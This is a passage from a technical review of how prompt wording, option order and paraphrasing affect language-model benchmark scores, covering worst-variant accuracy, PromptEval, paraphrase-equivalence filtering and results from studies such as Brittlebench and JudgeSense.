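| Always right on 95% of items, always wrong on the rest | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The models score within ten points of one another with three variants, but with 50, one of the same models appears useless and the others excellent. If p_i is the probability that a model correctly answers a randomly drawn variant of item i, and draws are independent, the expected score with k variants is the mean of p_i^k. The choice of k therefore determines how reliably a model must answer an item before it counts. An item contributes more than half a point to the expected count only if p_i exceeds 79% for k = 3, 93% for k = 10 or 98.6% for k = 50.

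A worst-variant accuracy of 70% over ten paraphrases can't be compared with one of 60% over 24 option orders. Studies do differ this much. RobustAlpacaEval (by Cao and colleagues, as described by Alkaeed and colleagues) has ten paraphrases per request, and Liu and colleagues use between 4 and 151 orders.

The number of variants can also differ within a single test. Of the 191 questions that Cheng and colleagues used, 107 have four options and 84 have two. To get credit, a model must answer a four-option question correctly in all 24 orders, but a two-option question in only two. Faghih and colleagues discard paraphrases that fail their checks of meaning, so some of their questions have more paraphrases than others. One remedy is to fix k at the smallest number of variants that any item has and apply the formula C(c, k) / C(n, k) to each item. This also makes studies with different numbers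 of variants comparable in this respect, if they publish item-level results and use similar kinds of variant.

Some reported trends need the same correction. Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI's Decisions API, a service that picks one option from a list, retained 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options but only 44.2% with 151. They tested each question in as many orders as it had options, so the longer list gave the model 151 chances to fail instead of 4. The longer list may also have been harder to handle. The flip rate doesn't rise just because more orders are tested.

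Adding variants can only remove items from the count. Worst-variant accuracy measured on some of the possible variants is therefore an upper bound on the figure for all of them. For paraphrases, a bound is all we can measure this way, because nobody can list every paraphrase. Best-variant accuracy on a subset is likewise a lower bound. If the model samples its replies at random, chance errors will also remove items as k grows, even if the wording has no effect.

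Scores depend much less on k under a less strict rule, such as counting an item as correct when at least 90% of its variants are answered correctly. The first imaginary model, which scored 8% with 50 variants under the strict rule, now scores about 96%. The third still scores 95%. This rule tolerates occasional errors, but it also passes an item on which one particular wording reliably produces a wrong answer.

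### Choosing orders with a Latin square

Four options have 24 possible orders, and ten have 3,628,800. To keep the number manageable, Liu and colleagues take their orders from a Latin square, a grid in which every option appears once in every row and once in every column. For four options it might look like this:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | C | B | D |
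| Order 2 | B | D | C | A |
| Order 3 | C | A | D | B |
| Order 4 | D | B | A | C |

Here the letters stand for the contents of the options, not the labels the model sees. Each question gets its own randomly drawn square, which is the same for all models. The correct option appears in every position exactly once, so a model that favours the first position gains nothing on average from where the right answers were in the original test. A model that never chooses the last option will fail in the row where the correct option comes last, so four orders are enough to reveal this bias.

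The order of the wrong options can also change a model's answer. Cheng and colleagues asked LLaVA which cartoon character was on a clock and kept the right answer, Mickey Mouse, in second place while they rearranged the wrong options. The model's answer changed to Bugs Bunny. A Latin square covers all the positions but only a few arrangements of the other options, so it can easily miss this kind of failure.

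To see how much the Latin-square orders missed, Liu and colleagues ran two models, Kev 4B and Kev 9B, through all 24 orders of 300 questions from each of two four-option tests, MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and ARC (school science). Worst-variant accuracy with all 24 orders was 4.3 to 5.3 points lower on MMLU and 2.3 to 2.7 points lower on ARC than with the four Latin-square orders. On 100 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, it was 2 to 4 points lower with 50 random orders than with the ten Latin-square orders. Fifty orders are a tiny fraction of those possible, so the accuracies measured with them are still upper bounds on worst-variant accuracy over all orders.

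Kev 9B scored 65.3% on MMLU with four orders and 61.0% with 24. If every question had had the same independent chance of a right answer in each order, a score of 65.3% over four orders would have implied about 8% over 24. Evidently, Kev 9B is much closer to the second and third imaginary models than to the first, and if it got a question right in all four orders, it would usually get it right in any order.

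Testers can also save runs by moving on from an item as soon as the model gets one variant wrong, because the item then counts as wrong regardless of the other variants. Going through the five-by-three table from left to right, a tester would need 10 runs instead of 15. However, the results from those runs are no longer a fair sample for calculating average accuracy or the flip rate.

### Estimating template scores with PromptEval

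Measuring worst-template accuracy takes many runs because the whole test must be repeated under each template. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so 100 templates would take 1.4 million runs per model. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval, which estimates the scores of all the templates from fewer than 5% of those runs. It targets the whole distribution of template scores, from which a tester can read quantiles. The 5% quantile is the lowest score that at least 5% of the templates do not exceed. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest it as a measure of what users with no skill at writing prompts will get, the median as typical performance, and the 95% quantile as what an expert could achieve.

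PromptEval first chooses which combinations of item and template to run. It repeatedly takes one of the templates with the fewest runs so far and pairs it with one of the least-used items not yet run with that template. This keeps the number of runs roughly equal across templates and across items. Picking combinations entirely at random would leave some templates with hardly any results.

The second step is to fit a statistical model to the results. Each template j gets a number θ_j for how helpful it is, and each item i gets a number β_i for how hard it is:

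probability that Y_ij = 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_j − β_i)))

This is the Rasch model from educational testing, with templates in place of pupils. If one template has θ = 1 and another has θ = 0, their probabilities of a right answer are 88% and 73% on an easy item (β = −1), and 50% and 27% on a hard item (β = 1). Fitting the model means finding the values that make the observed results most probable, which is ordinary logistic regression and takes a few seconds on a laptop.

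It is hard to estimate a separate θ reliably for each of hundreds of templates from a few hundred results, so more advanced versions calculate θ_j from features of the template's text. The features can be simple, such as the number of line breaks or colons, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers in which similar texts get similar values. If templates with colons have done badly so far, a barely tested template with colons gets a lower estimate.

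Third, PromptEval fills the gaps. For each template it adds up the actual results on items it has run and the predicted probabilities on the others:

estimated accuracy of template j = (right answers on tested items + predicted probabilities on untested items) / N

On a five-item test, a model might answer only two items under a given template, getting one right and one wrong. The template's raw accuracy is then 50%. But if those two items were hard and the predicted chances of a correct answer on the other three are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the estimated accuracy is (1 + 2.5) / 5, or 70%. The last step is to sort the estimates for all the templates and read off the quantiles.

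Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks with complete grids of results, each covering 100 to 259 templates and 11 to 16 models. They hid most of each grid and compared the estimates with the full results. Even the plain Rasch version was much more accurate than averaging each template's available results. On MMLU, they could estimate quantiles accurately across 100 templates with no more evaluations than two ordinary single-template runs require. The advantage over plain averaging shrank when they kept only a fifth of the templates, since there was then less to gain from pooling.

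They also prove that the estimates converge to the true distribution as the numbers of templates and items grow, assuming the statistical model is right. This is a strong assumption, because the formula makes a better template better on every item, but the templates in the five-by-three table are equally good overall and fail on different items.

This matters little for template scores, but it means the fitted model can't be used to estimate worst-variant accuracy. If fitted to the complete table, the model would give all three templates the same θ and each variant of items 2, 3 and 4 a 2/3 chance of a right answer. Multiplying the probabilities over the three templates gives each of these items a 30% chance of being answered correctly on all three, so the predicted worst-variant accuracy is 38%, nearly twice the true 20%. The sampled results are also of limited help. With 200 runs on a task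 of 100 items, each item has two results, which is enough to estimate worst-variant accuracy over two variants but not over ten.

### Why a low quantile is easier to estimate than the minimum

In Maia Polo and colleagues' experiments, most versions of PromptEval could estimate the median accurately from 200 runs, but quantiles near either end usually needed more. The minimum lies at the very end, and there are three reasons to prefer something like the 5% quantile.

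The minimum accuracy depends on how many templates the tester tries. Suppose the accuracies of all templates people might write follow a bell curve with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the tester can measure each accuracy exactly.

| Templates tried | Expected lowest accuracy | 5% quantile of all possible templates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| 100 | 47.5% | 51.8% |
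| 1,000 | 43.8% | 51.8% |

The lowest score keeps falling as the search covers more templates, just as worst-variant accuracy does. The quantile is fixed, and sampling more templates brings the estimate closer to it.

A random sample of templates can also miss the worst ones. A sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst 5% of a very large pool, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95^59, or just under 0.05. For the same chance of including the single worst of 1,000 templates, a tester would have to try 950.

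Measurement error also distorts the minimum more than it distorts a low quantile. Suppose 100 templates all have a true accuracy of exactly 60%, and each is tested on its own random sample of 100 items. Each result has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the lowest of the 100 will be around 48%, and the 12-point gap could be mistaken for an effect of the template. The observed 5% quantile will be about 52%, which is 8 points too low. PromptEval reduces this error by pooling information across templates, but the template with the lowest estimate is still often one whose estimate happens to be too low.

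Both figures are hard to interpret without a description of the template pool. A pool of near-copies of one sensible template, for example, will have a high 5% quantile. PromptEval takes the list of templates as given, and Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the list is now the main problem.

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's score as a random quantity over all the ways to change a prompt without changing its meaning. It estimates the score's moments, such as the mean and variance, and uses them to calculate how many resampled prompts a trustworthy evaluation needs. The paper applies this method to five frontier models.

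If template scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the mean of m randomly chosen templates has a standard error of 5/√m points, so estimating the mean to within 2 points with 95% confidence takes about 24 templates. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, four templates are enough. A similar formula for the minimum requires knowing the shape of the distribution's lower end, where a sample has the fewest templates.

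### Unstable rankings of prompts

Developers look for the best template more often than the worst, and the top of a ranking is also unreliable. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts each for MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on three open models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the prompts on five random samples of 50, 100 or 200 items. The model and the prompts stayed the same, so any change in the ranking came from the choice of items.

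For Phi-3-mini on GSM8K with 200 items, the prompt rankings from different samples had an average correlation of 0.91, but only 20% of the pairs of samples agreed on the best prompt. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, also with 200 items, each of the five samples produced a different best prompt. Du and colleagues explain that rankings are unstable mostly among prompts of similar quality, and that clearly bad prompts are easy to spot. The lowest-ranked template may therefore be easier to identify than the highest if it is much worse than the rest. If several are about equally bad, which one ranks last will depend on the sample.

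Their proposed remedy is to choose by a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a penalty for variability:

bound = mean score − z × (standard deviation / √number of samples)

With z = 1 and five samples, a prompt that averages 62% with a standard deviation of 8 points scores 58.4%, and one that averages 61% with a standard deviation of 2 scores 60.1%, so the rule picks the steadier prompt. Du and colleagues tested the rule by choosing a prompt on four samples and scoring it on the fifth. The most striking gain was for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with 50 items, from 22.8% to 31.2%. But across all 18 combinations of model, test and sample size, the rule did better than choosing by the mean in six, worse in four and the same in eight. The evidence that the rule helps is thin, because the Qwen results have standard deviations of about 12 points and each figure is based on only five held-out samples.

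## Deciding whether two wordings ask the same question

Every score in the last two sections relies on the variants of an item being equivalent. If one variant asks something slightly different, a model may be right to change its answer, but the change will still count as instability in the flip rate.

Whether two wordings are equivalent depends on context more than the usual definition suggests. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as units of language with the same meaning but possibly different words and structures. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" mean nearly the same thing if the speaker has one dog. But replacing "chihuahuas" with "dogs" in "I dislike chihuahuas" changes the meaning, since the speaker may be fond of dogs in general.

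### Three standards of equivalence

The loosest standard requires only that both wordings have the same correct answer. A stricter one is mutual entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Mia bought three pencils" entails "Mia bought pencils", but not the reverse. Questions are neither true nor false, so for a yes-or-no question we compare the statements that a "yes" would assert. Other questions are equivalent if every complete answer to one is also a complete answer to the other. The strictest standard also requires the same tone and output format.

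Five small changes show where the standards part ways.

| Change | Original | Changed version | Same correct answer? | Mutual entailment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | Do all mammals breathe air? | Do most mammals breathe air? | Yes | No: "all" entails "most", but not the reverse |
| Presupposition | Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | Is Sydney still the capital of Australia? | Yes | No: "still" takes it for granted that Sydney once was |
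| Politeness | At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | Could you please tell me at what temperature water boils at sea level? | Yes | Yes, if read as a request |
| Hypothetical framing | How many days are there in a leap year? | If a pupil asked you how many days there are in a leap year, what would you say? | Yes | Doubtful: it asks what the model would say |
| Output format | Is 91 a prime number? Answer yes or no. | Is 91 a prime number? Answer true or false. | Only if the grader treats "no" and "false" alike | Yes |

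All five changed versions fail the strictest standard. That makes it a poor fit for measuring natural variation, since real users do say "please".

The same-answer standard has the opposite weakness. The quantifier change in the table preserves the answer only because of the particular fact being asked about. Changing "Do all mammals lay eggs?" to "Do some mammals lay eggs?" turns the answer from no to yes. Adding "still" to the Sydney question leaves the answer at "no" but falsely implies that Sydney was once the national capital. A model that gets that version wrong has trouble with false assumptions, which is a different fault from sensitivity to wording.

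Two problems can have the same answer without asking the same question. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) write such variants of school mathematics problems, for example by changing a spreading plague to a spreading rumour while keeping the numbers and the calculation. They don't present these variants as paraphrases, and a model that solves the plague problem but not the rumour problem hasn't violated paraphrase invariance.

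People disagree about borderline cases whichever standard they use. In *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024), a semantics expert and a student labeled 338 pairs of very similar sentences. They disagreed on 56 pairs and couldn't settle 13 of those by discussion. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Generating and filtering paraphrases

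Faghih and colleagues use a procedure meant to apply roughly the middle standard. The question "In what year did the Berlin Wall fall?" and four invented candidates illustrate how it works.

| Candidate | Lexical overlap | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| In which year did the Berlin Wall fall? | 7/8 = 0.88 | The overlap filter discards it |
| When did builders put up the Berlin Wall? | 4/8 = 0.50 | The model judge rejects it |
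| On what date did the Berlin Wall fall? | 6/8 = 0.75 | It fails the two-way entailment check, if the judge misses it |
| The Berlin Wall came down in what year? | 6/8 = 0.75 | It passes |

GPT-4.1-mini writes the candidate rewordings under instructions to keep each question's meaning, intent and sentiment. Some prompts include a randomly chosen structural tip, such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive voice. Others specify a formal, casual, polite, confident, neutral, supportive or inquisitive tone.

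A filter then removes near-copies by keeping only candidates whose lexical overlap with the original is below 0.8. Lexical overlap is the number of words the two texts share, divided by the length of the shorter text. The filter does not check whether a candidate keeps the original's meaning, as the question about building the wall shows.

Two checks of meaning follow. GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as a judge, says yes or no to whether the two questions are interchangeable, with the same constraints and the same assumptions. A separate classifier, BART-large-MNLI, then estimates how likely it is that each text entails the other, and the pair must reach 0.75 in both directions. A date gives away the year but a year doesn't give away the date, so the third candidate should fail in one direction. (Entailment is a relation between statements, so using the classifier on questions stretches it somewhat.)

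Finally, five annotators judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the pipeline on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 94.6% from MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and 92.4% from GSM8K.

Because the same model wrote and judged the paraphrases, Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with GPT-5 as a second judge that also had to approve each paraphrase. Agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7%, and the average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.44 to 7.30. They conclude that their findings don't depend on the strictness of the filter, which is true of the general pattern, but the strongest models' results improved noticeably. The share of questions on which GPT-4.1-mini's original result differed from its most common result across paraphrases fell from 2.66%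 to 1.35%, while Llama 3 8B's share fell only from 13.68% to 13.10%. The counts for GPT-4.1-mini are small, but one would expect this difference, because bad paraphrases account for more of a model's apparent mistakes when it makes few real ones.

### How far to trust a model judge

How strictly a model judges equivalence depends on how the tester words the question. Michail and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B whether pairs of sentences were "paraphrases", and it missed 9.0% of pairs that were certain to be paraphrases. When they asked whether the sentences were "semantically equivalent", it missed 34.7%, but its average false acceptance rate over five collections of non-paraphrases fell from 9.3% to 1.2%. The two phrases don't mean quite the same thing, so some of this shift is legitimate. Still, a tester who reports only that "a model verified equivalence" leaves out the wording of the question,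 which can change the verdict.

An automatic judge can be wrong even when it gives a high score. *SPARTA* (2025) searches for paraphrases that make image-analysis models fail, and it checks its judge against hand labels for 310 of the resulting pairs. Most of the judge's errors were on pairs it had given its top score. Some of the accepted paraphrases from one attack method were so long or abstract that they resembled riddles.

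An easier check is to compare embeddings. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests rewordings of grading instructions, the prompts had an average embedding similarity of 0.93, well above the commonly used threshold of 0.80. But similar embeddings show mainly that two texts are about similar things, and a single "not" can reverse an instruction without changing its subject. The study sensibly also had human raters judge whether each pair of prompts required the same task.

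When a multiple-choice question is reworded, the original options must also still answer it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol, when shown only the incomplete stem of a survey question, misread the question and wrote five versions that the options couldn't answer. Once the prompt included the options, all five rewrites were usable.

### Unchanged answers and inverted labels

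Romanou and colleagues, whose criterion is close to the same-answer standard, report that 99.8% of judged cases passed. GPT-5 judged 2,400 altered questions and rejected five. The alterations covered only four word-level changes: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. The failures occurred where a change affected a word essential to the question's logic, for instance by splitting "greater than" or deleting an "of" between two quantities. All five came from two tests and two kinds of change, which together made up at most 400 of the questions, so the failure rate there was at least 1.25%.

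The 99.8% figure doesn't cover paraphrases. Three annotators rated those separately for quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. A high rating is good evidence that the meaning is similar, but it doesn't directly measure whether the correct answer stayed the same.

Bellibatlu (2026), in *JudgeSense*, studies language models that grade other models' work, and here the variants are grading instructions. The benchmark has twenty templates, five for each of four grading tasks, which makes forty possible pairs. A structural audit checks four things:

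- Label space: both templates allow the same set of verdicts.
- Polarity: each verdict means the same under both, so "yes" is never praise in one and criticism in the other.
- Construct: both ask about the same quality, such as factual accuracy.
- Non-triviality: the templates differ by more than a cosmetic edit.

Fixed rules can determine whether two instructions share a label space and polarity, because these are matters of form. It is harder to tell whether the instructions ask about the same quality, and Bellibatlu acknowledges that no person or model independently scored the forty pairs. The audit is therefore stronger than an embedding check on the points it covers, but it provides less evidence about meaning than Faghih and colleagues' annotators do.

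The polarity rule exists because the first version of JudgeSense broke it. One of its templates asked whether a response was factually correct, and another asked whether the response contained factual errors. A grader that understood both would answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second about the same accurate response, and the benchmark recorded this as disagreement.

If one of five templates is inverted, four of the ten possible pairs include it, so a flawless grader would have a flip rate of 40% if all pairs were equally common. The first version reported about 37% for eight of its nine models. This uniformity revealed the defect, because models from different companies are unlikely to be equally unstable, but all of them were given the same faulty test. Bellibatlu has since withdrawn the data and discarded the number, keeping only that inference. The current version has no inverted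 templates and also compares each grader with its own answers to repeated identical prompts.

A model judge, GPT-4o-mini, had also checked the pairs in the withdrawn version. It approved 494 of 500 as semantically equivalent, so most of the pairs with the inverted template must have been approved. That judgment was defensible, because answering either template gives the same information. But the two templates have different correct answers, which is what matters when a score compares labels.

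### Why one invalid variant does more damage to a worst-variant score

Suppose a perfect model takes a test with ten variants per item, and 2% of all variants are invalid and always marked wrong. Its average accuracy is 98%. But if the invalid variants are scattered independently, the share of items with at least one is

1 − 0.98^10 = 18%

so the model's worst-variant accuracy is only 82%. Clustering changes this result. If the same 2% of variants were concentrated in as few items as possible, they would spoil 2% of the items; if no two fell in the same item, they would spoil 20%. The average is 98% in every case.

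A variant that accidentally makes the question easier can also offset a broken variant when scores are averaged, but not when only the worst variant's score is counted.

On GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues' annotators rejected 7.6% of accepted paraphrases, assuming all the pairs they saw had passed the pipeline. At that rate, with 8.44 paraphrases per question, about half the questions would include at least one rejected wording. With GPT-5 as a second judge, that share falls to roughly 16%. Many rejected wordings will still have the same answer, and annotators make mistakes, so these shares are closer to upper limits than to estimates of the harm. They suggest that agreement above 90% is enough for an average over paraphrases but too low for a worst-variant score.

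Adversarial search makes the judge's mistakes matter more, because it selects rewordings that cause failures, and a rewording that changes the question is especially likely to cause one. The search therefore favours the invalid variants that the judge missed.

The variants that matter most are easy to find, and a tester can read them by hand. They are the ones that nearly all models fail and the ones that were a model's only error among the variants of an item. Reading these takes far less work than checking the whole set, but a tester who removes the bad variants found this way should apply the same rules to all models.

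### Do model-written paraphrases resemble what people write?

Faghih and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound on the instability real users would see, because their filtered paraphrases are less varied than real queries. This is reasonable for worst-variant accuracy, since adding wordings can't raise the score. It's less clear for the flip rate. The overlap filter removes near-identical wordings, which are probably common among people asking the same short question and may well get the same answer more often than the surviving paraphrases do.

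The choice of filter can affect the score. *PTEB* (2025) tested embedding models and found that their performance dropped more when the paraphraser made larger edits. Embedding models don't answer questions, so the evidence is indirect, but it is a good reason to report the overlap threshold with the result. All the paraphrases in *PTEB*'s main comparison came from one model, gemma3-27b, and the paper leaves open whether another model's style would change the rankings.

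Model-written paraphrases may also be easier than the originals. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model may standardise unusual language when it paraphrases, and that the models under test may do better on model-written text. A paraphraser can also repair a badly written question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), for example, instructs its paraphraser to complete sentence fragments naturally. This helps produce fluent text, but it removes some of the difficulty created by the fragments people write.

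The evidence that paraphrasing makes questions easier is mixed. With no worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.8 to 3.2 points higher on GPT-4o's paraphrases than on the original questions, but GPT-5 scored 4.6 to 5.7 points lower. If the paraphrases were simply easier, GPT-5 should have scored higher too. A direct test would give the same models human-written and model-written paraphrases of the same questions, edited to the same extent and checked for meaning in the same way.

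## How far rewording changes answers, scores and rankings

Published estimates of how much accuracy models lose when a prompt is changed in ways that should not affect the answer range from almost nothing to 76 points. The 76-point figure comes from a 2023 model on a single classification task, where researchers changed only the prompt's layout. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, lost less than half a point on average when another model reworded its exam questions. The studies tested different kinds of changes and measured the effects differently, and most of the models they tested are now old.

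### Layouts and instructions

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the layout of prompts. They wrote a set of rules that generates equivalent layouts. If a prompt labels its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:", the rules can put the labels in capitals, replace the colon with another separator or change the spacing between the parts. The words stay the same, so there is no need to check that the meaning has been preserved, as there would be with a paraphrase.

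One study tried ten random prompt layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in every prompt. The median spread between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points for every LLaMA-2 setting, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. In the main results, the valid option with the highest probability counted as the model's answer, so unreadable replies can't explain these spreads.

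Changing the layout could also reverse a comparison between two models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least 2 points under a different layout. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit the other, so giving all models the same layout doesn't make a comparison fair.

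Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions instead, testing 20 models on 39 tasks in about 6.5 million runs. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the rewordings, and a team member checked them by hand, which left roughly 240 templates per task for LMENTRY (simple word puzzles) and 175 for BIG-bench Hard (harder reasoning tasks). Replacing the single word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average, but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

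The templates often disagreed about which models were best. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all templates give the same ranking, was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. These values are easier to interpret as correlations. For m templates, the average rank correlation between two of them is

(m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

which is almost equal to W when m is 240. On the worst LMENTRY task, then, the rankings from two randomly chosen templates had a correlation of only about 0.27.

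The most dramatic examples in the study are less informative, because Mizrahi and colleagues picked the pairs of templates that disagreed most. In one pair, the model T0pp ranked first with one template and ninth with the other on the same task. With 240 templates there are 28,680 pairs, so some are bound to look extreme. Each template also ran on only 100 items, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. If different templates got different items, some of the disagreement is due to the choice of items.

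### The same question in other words

The studies of layouts and instructions changed the whole test at once, but Faghih and colleagues reworded individual questions, generating and filtering the new versions as described in the previous section. They tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and six sizes of Qwen 3, on 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500.

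Average accuracy changed little. In 42 of the 52 combinations of model and test, it stayed within 5 percentage points of the accuracy on the original questions. The largest change was a drop from 80.7% to 73.5%, for Qwen3 1.7B on MATH-500.

Results on individual questions were much less stable than the overall score. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions right in their original wording, and 38.4% when each question was scored by its most common result across paraphrases. But 11.3% of the questions it had got right were no longer right by the second method, and 7.2% of the others became right. These changes made up 4.3% and 4.4% of the whole test, or nearly one question in eleven in total.

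GPT-4o's changes were less balanced. After rewording, 6.3% of its SimpleQA answers stopped being correct and 2.9% became correct, so its score fell by 3.4 points. A model's score may fall like this because it memorised the published wording during training. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorisation can't explain the gains, though it could still account for part of the losses.

They also counted the questions whose variants received different labels ("correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", but only right or wrong for mathematics). This happened on 29.7% of SimpleQA questions for GPT-4.1. The highest share for any model on any test was 47.6%, for Qwen3 0.6B on GSM8K.

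Some of these shares appear to be too low. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 was right on at least one variant of 85.7% of the questions and on every variant of 58.5%. So 27.2% of the questions had both a correct answer and an incorrect or missing one, which means their labels conflict, but the reported share with conflicting labels is 21.0%. These two figures can't both be right if they cover the same variants.

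The appendix gives accuracy by variant for all the models. These are some of the results for the two factual tests, without extended reasoning:

| Test and model | Original wording | Average over variants | Worst-variant accuracy | Best-variant accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
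| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 28.8% | 15.3% | 47.8% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 19.8% | 17.4% | 7.6% | 31.0% |

GPT-4.1 keeps 79% of its average accuracy in the worst case on TruthfulQA and 67% on SimpleQA. GPT-4o keeps only 44% on SimpleQA.

The appendix gives two different sets of worst-variant figures for the mathematics tests. GPT-4.1's worst-variant accuracy on GSM8K, the share of questions it got right on every variant, is 70.0% in one place and 87.2% in another. The lower figure fits the rest of the data better. GPT-4.1 got at least one variant right on 96.5% of the questions, so a worst-variant accuracy of 70.0% would mean mixed results on 26.5%. The conflict rates listed beside the 70.0% figure also work out at 26.5%. By the same calculation, Qwen3 0.6B had mixed results on about 65% of GSM8K questions, well above the headline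 maximum of 47.6%.

Even if 70.0% is the correct figure, it probably makes GPT-4.1 look worse than it is. Annotators rejected 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases they checked, so about half of the questions may have at least one doubtful paraphrase. Faulty paraphrases could also explain most of the fall in average accuracy on this test. All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points, although their original scores ranged from 63% to 95%. If every rejected paraphrase led to a wrong answer, a model that started at 95% would lose about 6 points and one that started at 63% would lose about 4. Faghih and colleagues measured similar losses of 5.3 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 4.4 for Qwen3 0.6B. The SimpleQA and TruthfulQA figures are better evidence of real instability, because annotators accepted nearly all of the paraphrases in those tests.

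### Typos, stray characters and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues compared rewording with other harmless changes on the same questions. Brittlebench alters each question in 15 ways, which fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes: typos, deleted function words, split or merged words, and extra spaces.
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
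- Paraphrases: GPT-4o changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure or whatever it likes.

The main results cover two commercial models and six open ones on six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA (very hard science questions). The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the six tests, for one change from each of three groups. A minus sign means the score rose.

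| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Quotation marks | Changed sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | −2.4 |
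| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 21.6 | −1.8 |

Typos hurt every model, while paraphrases did little harm to any except GPT-5. But each word had a 50% chance of being altered in the typo setting, so a typical question contained far more typos than most people make. Answers can also change even when the average effect is near zero, as GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA show.

GPT-5's results are weak evidence of how the model behaves in normal use. It answered with minimal reasoning, although the prompt encouraged models to reason first and left plenty of room for it, and it scored below even Qwen3 4B on the original questions. Its 5.7-point loss under paraphrasing also varied widely across the six tests, and resampling them gives a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points.

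The Brittlebench paper's headline figure of about 21% is for Llama 3.1 8B with quotation marks around the prompt. When the prompt also contained worked examples, adding the quotation marks lowered the model's score from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing would score higher, so the model probably failed to give a readable answer to many questions.

Combining changes usually made results worse. For Qwen3 8B on MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered accuracy by about 45 points, and the loss depended on which change came first.

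Word-level changes that seem harmless in ordinary text may not be harmless in code. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, they cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied broken words from the prompt into their programs, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which can't run. A person would work out the intended name, but a space inside a name isn't a superficial change in a programming language.

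In Brittlebench, the share of variance attributed to prompt changes was about half for most open models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds, because each version ran only once. This matters most for GPT-5, which has no temperature setting. The shares also cover all 15 changes together, only three of which are plain paraphrases, and a harsher mixture would give higher shares.

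Prompt changes accounted for more than half of the variation on MMLU and GPQA, but on the other four tests most of the variation came from differences in question difficulty. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models now have similar knowledge of the MMLU and GPQA material, so they differ mainly in how sensitive they are to the prompt. Guessing is another possible explanation for GPQA, since a guessed answer can easily change when the prompt does.

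### Why some rankings hold and others don't

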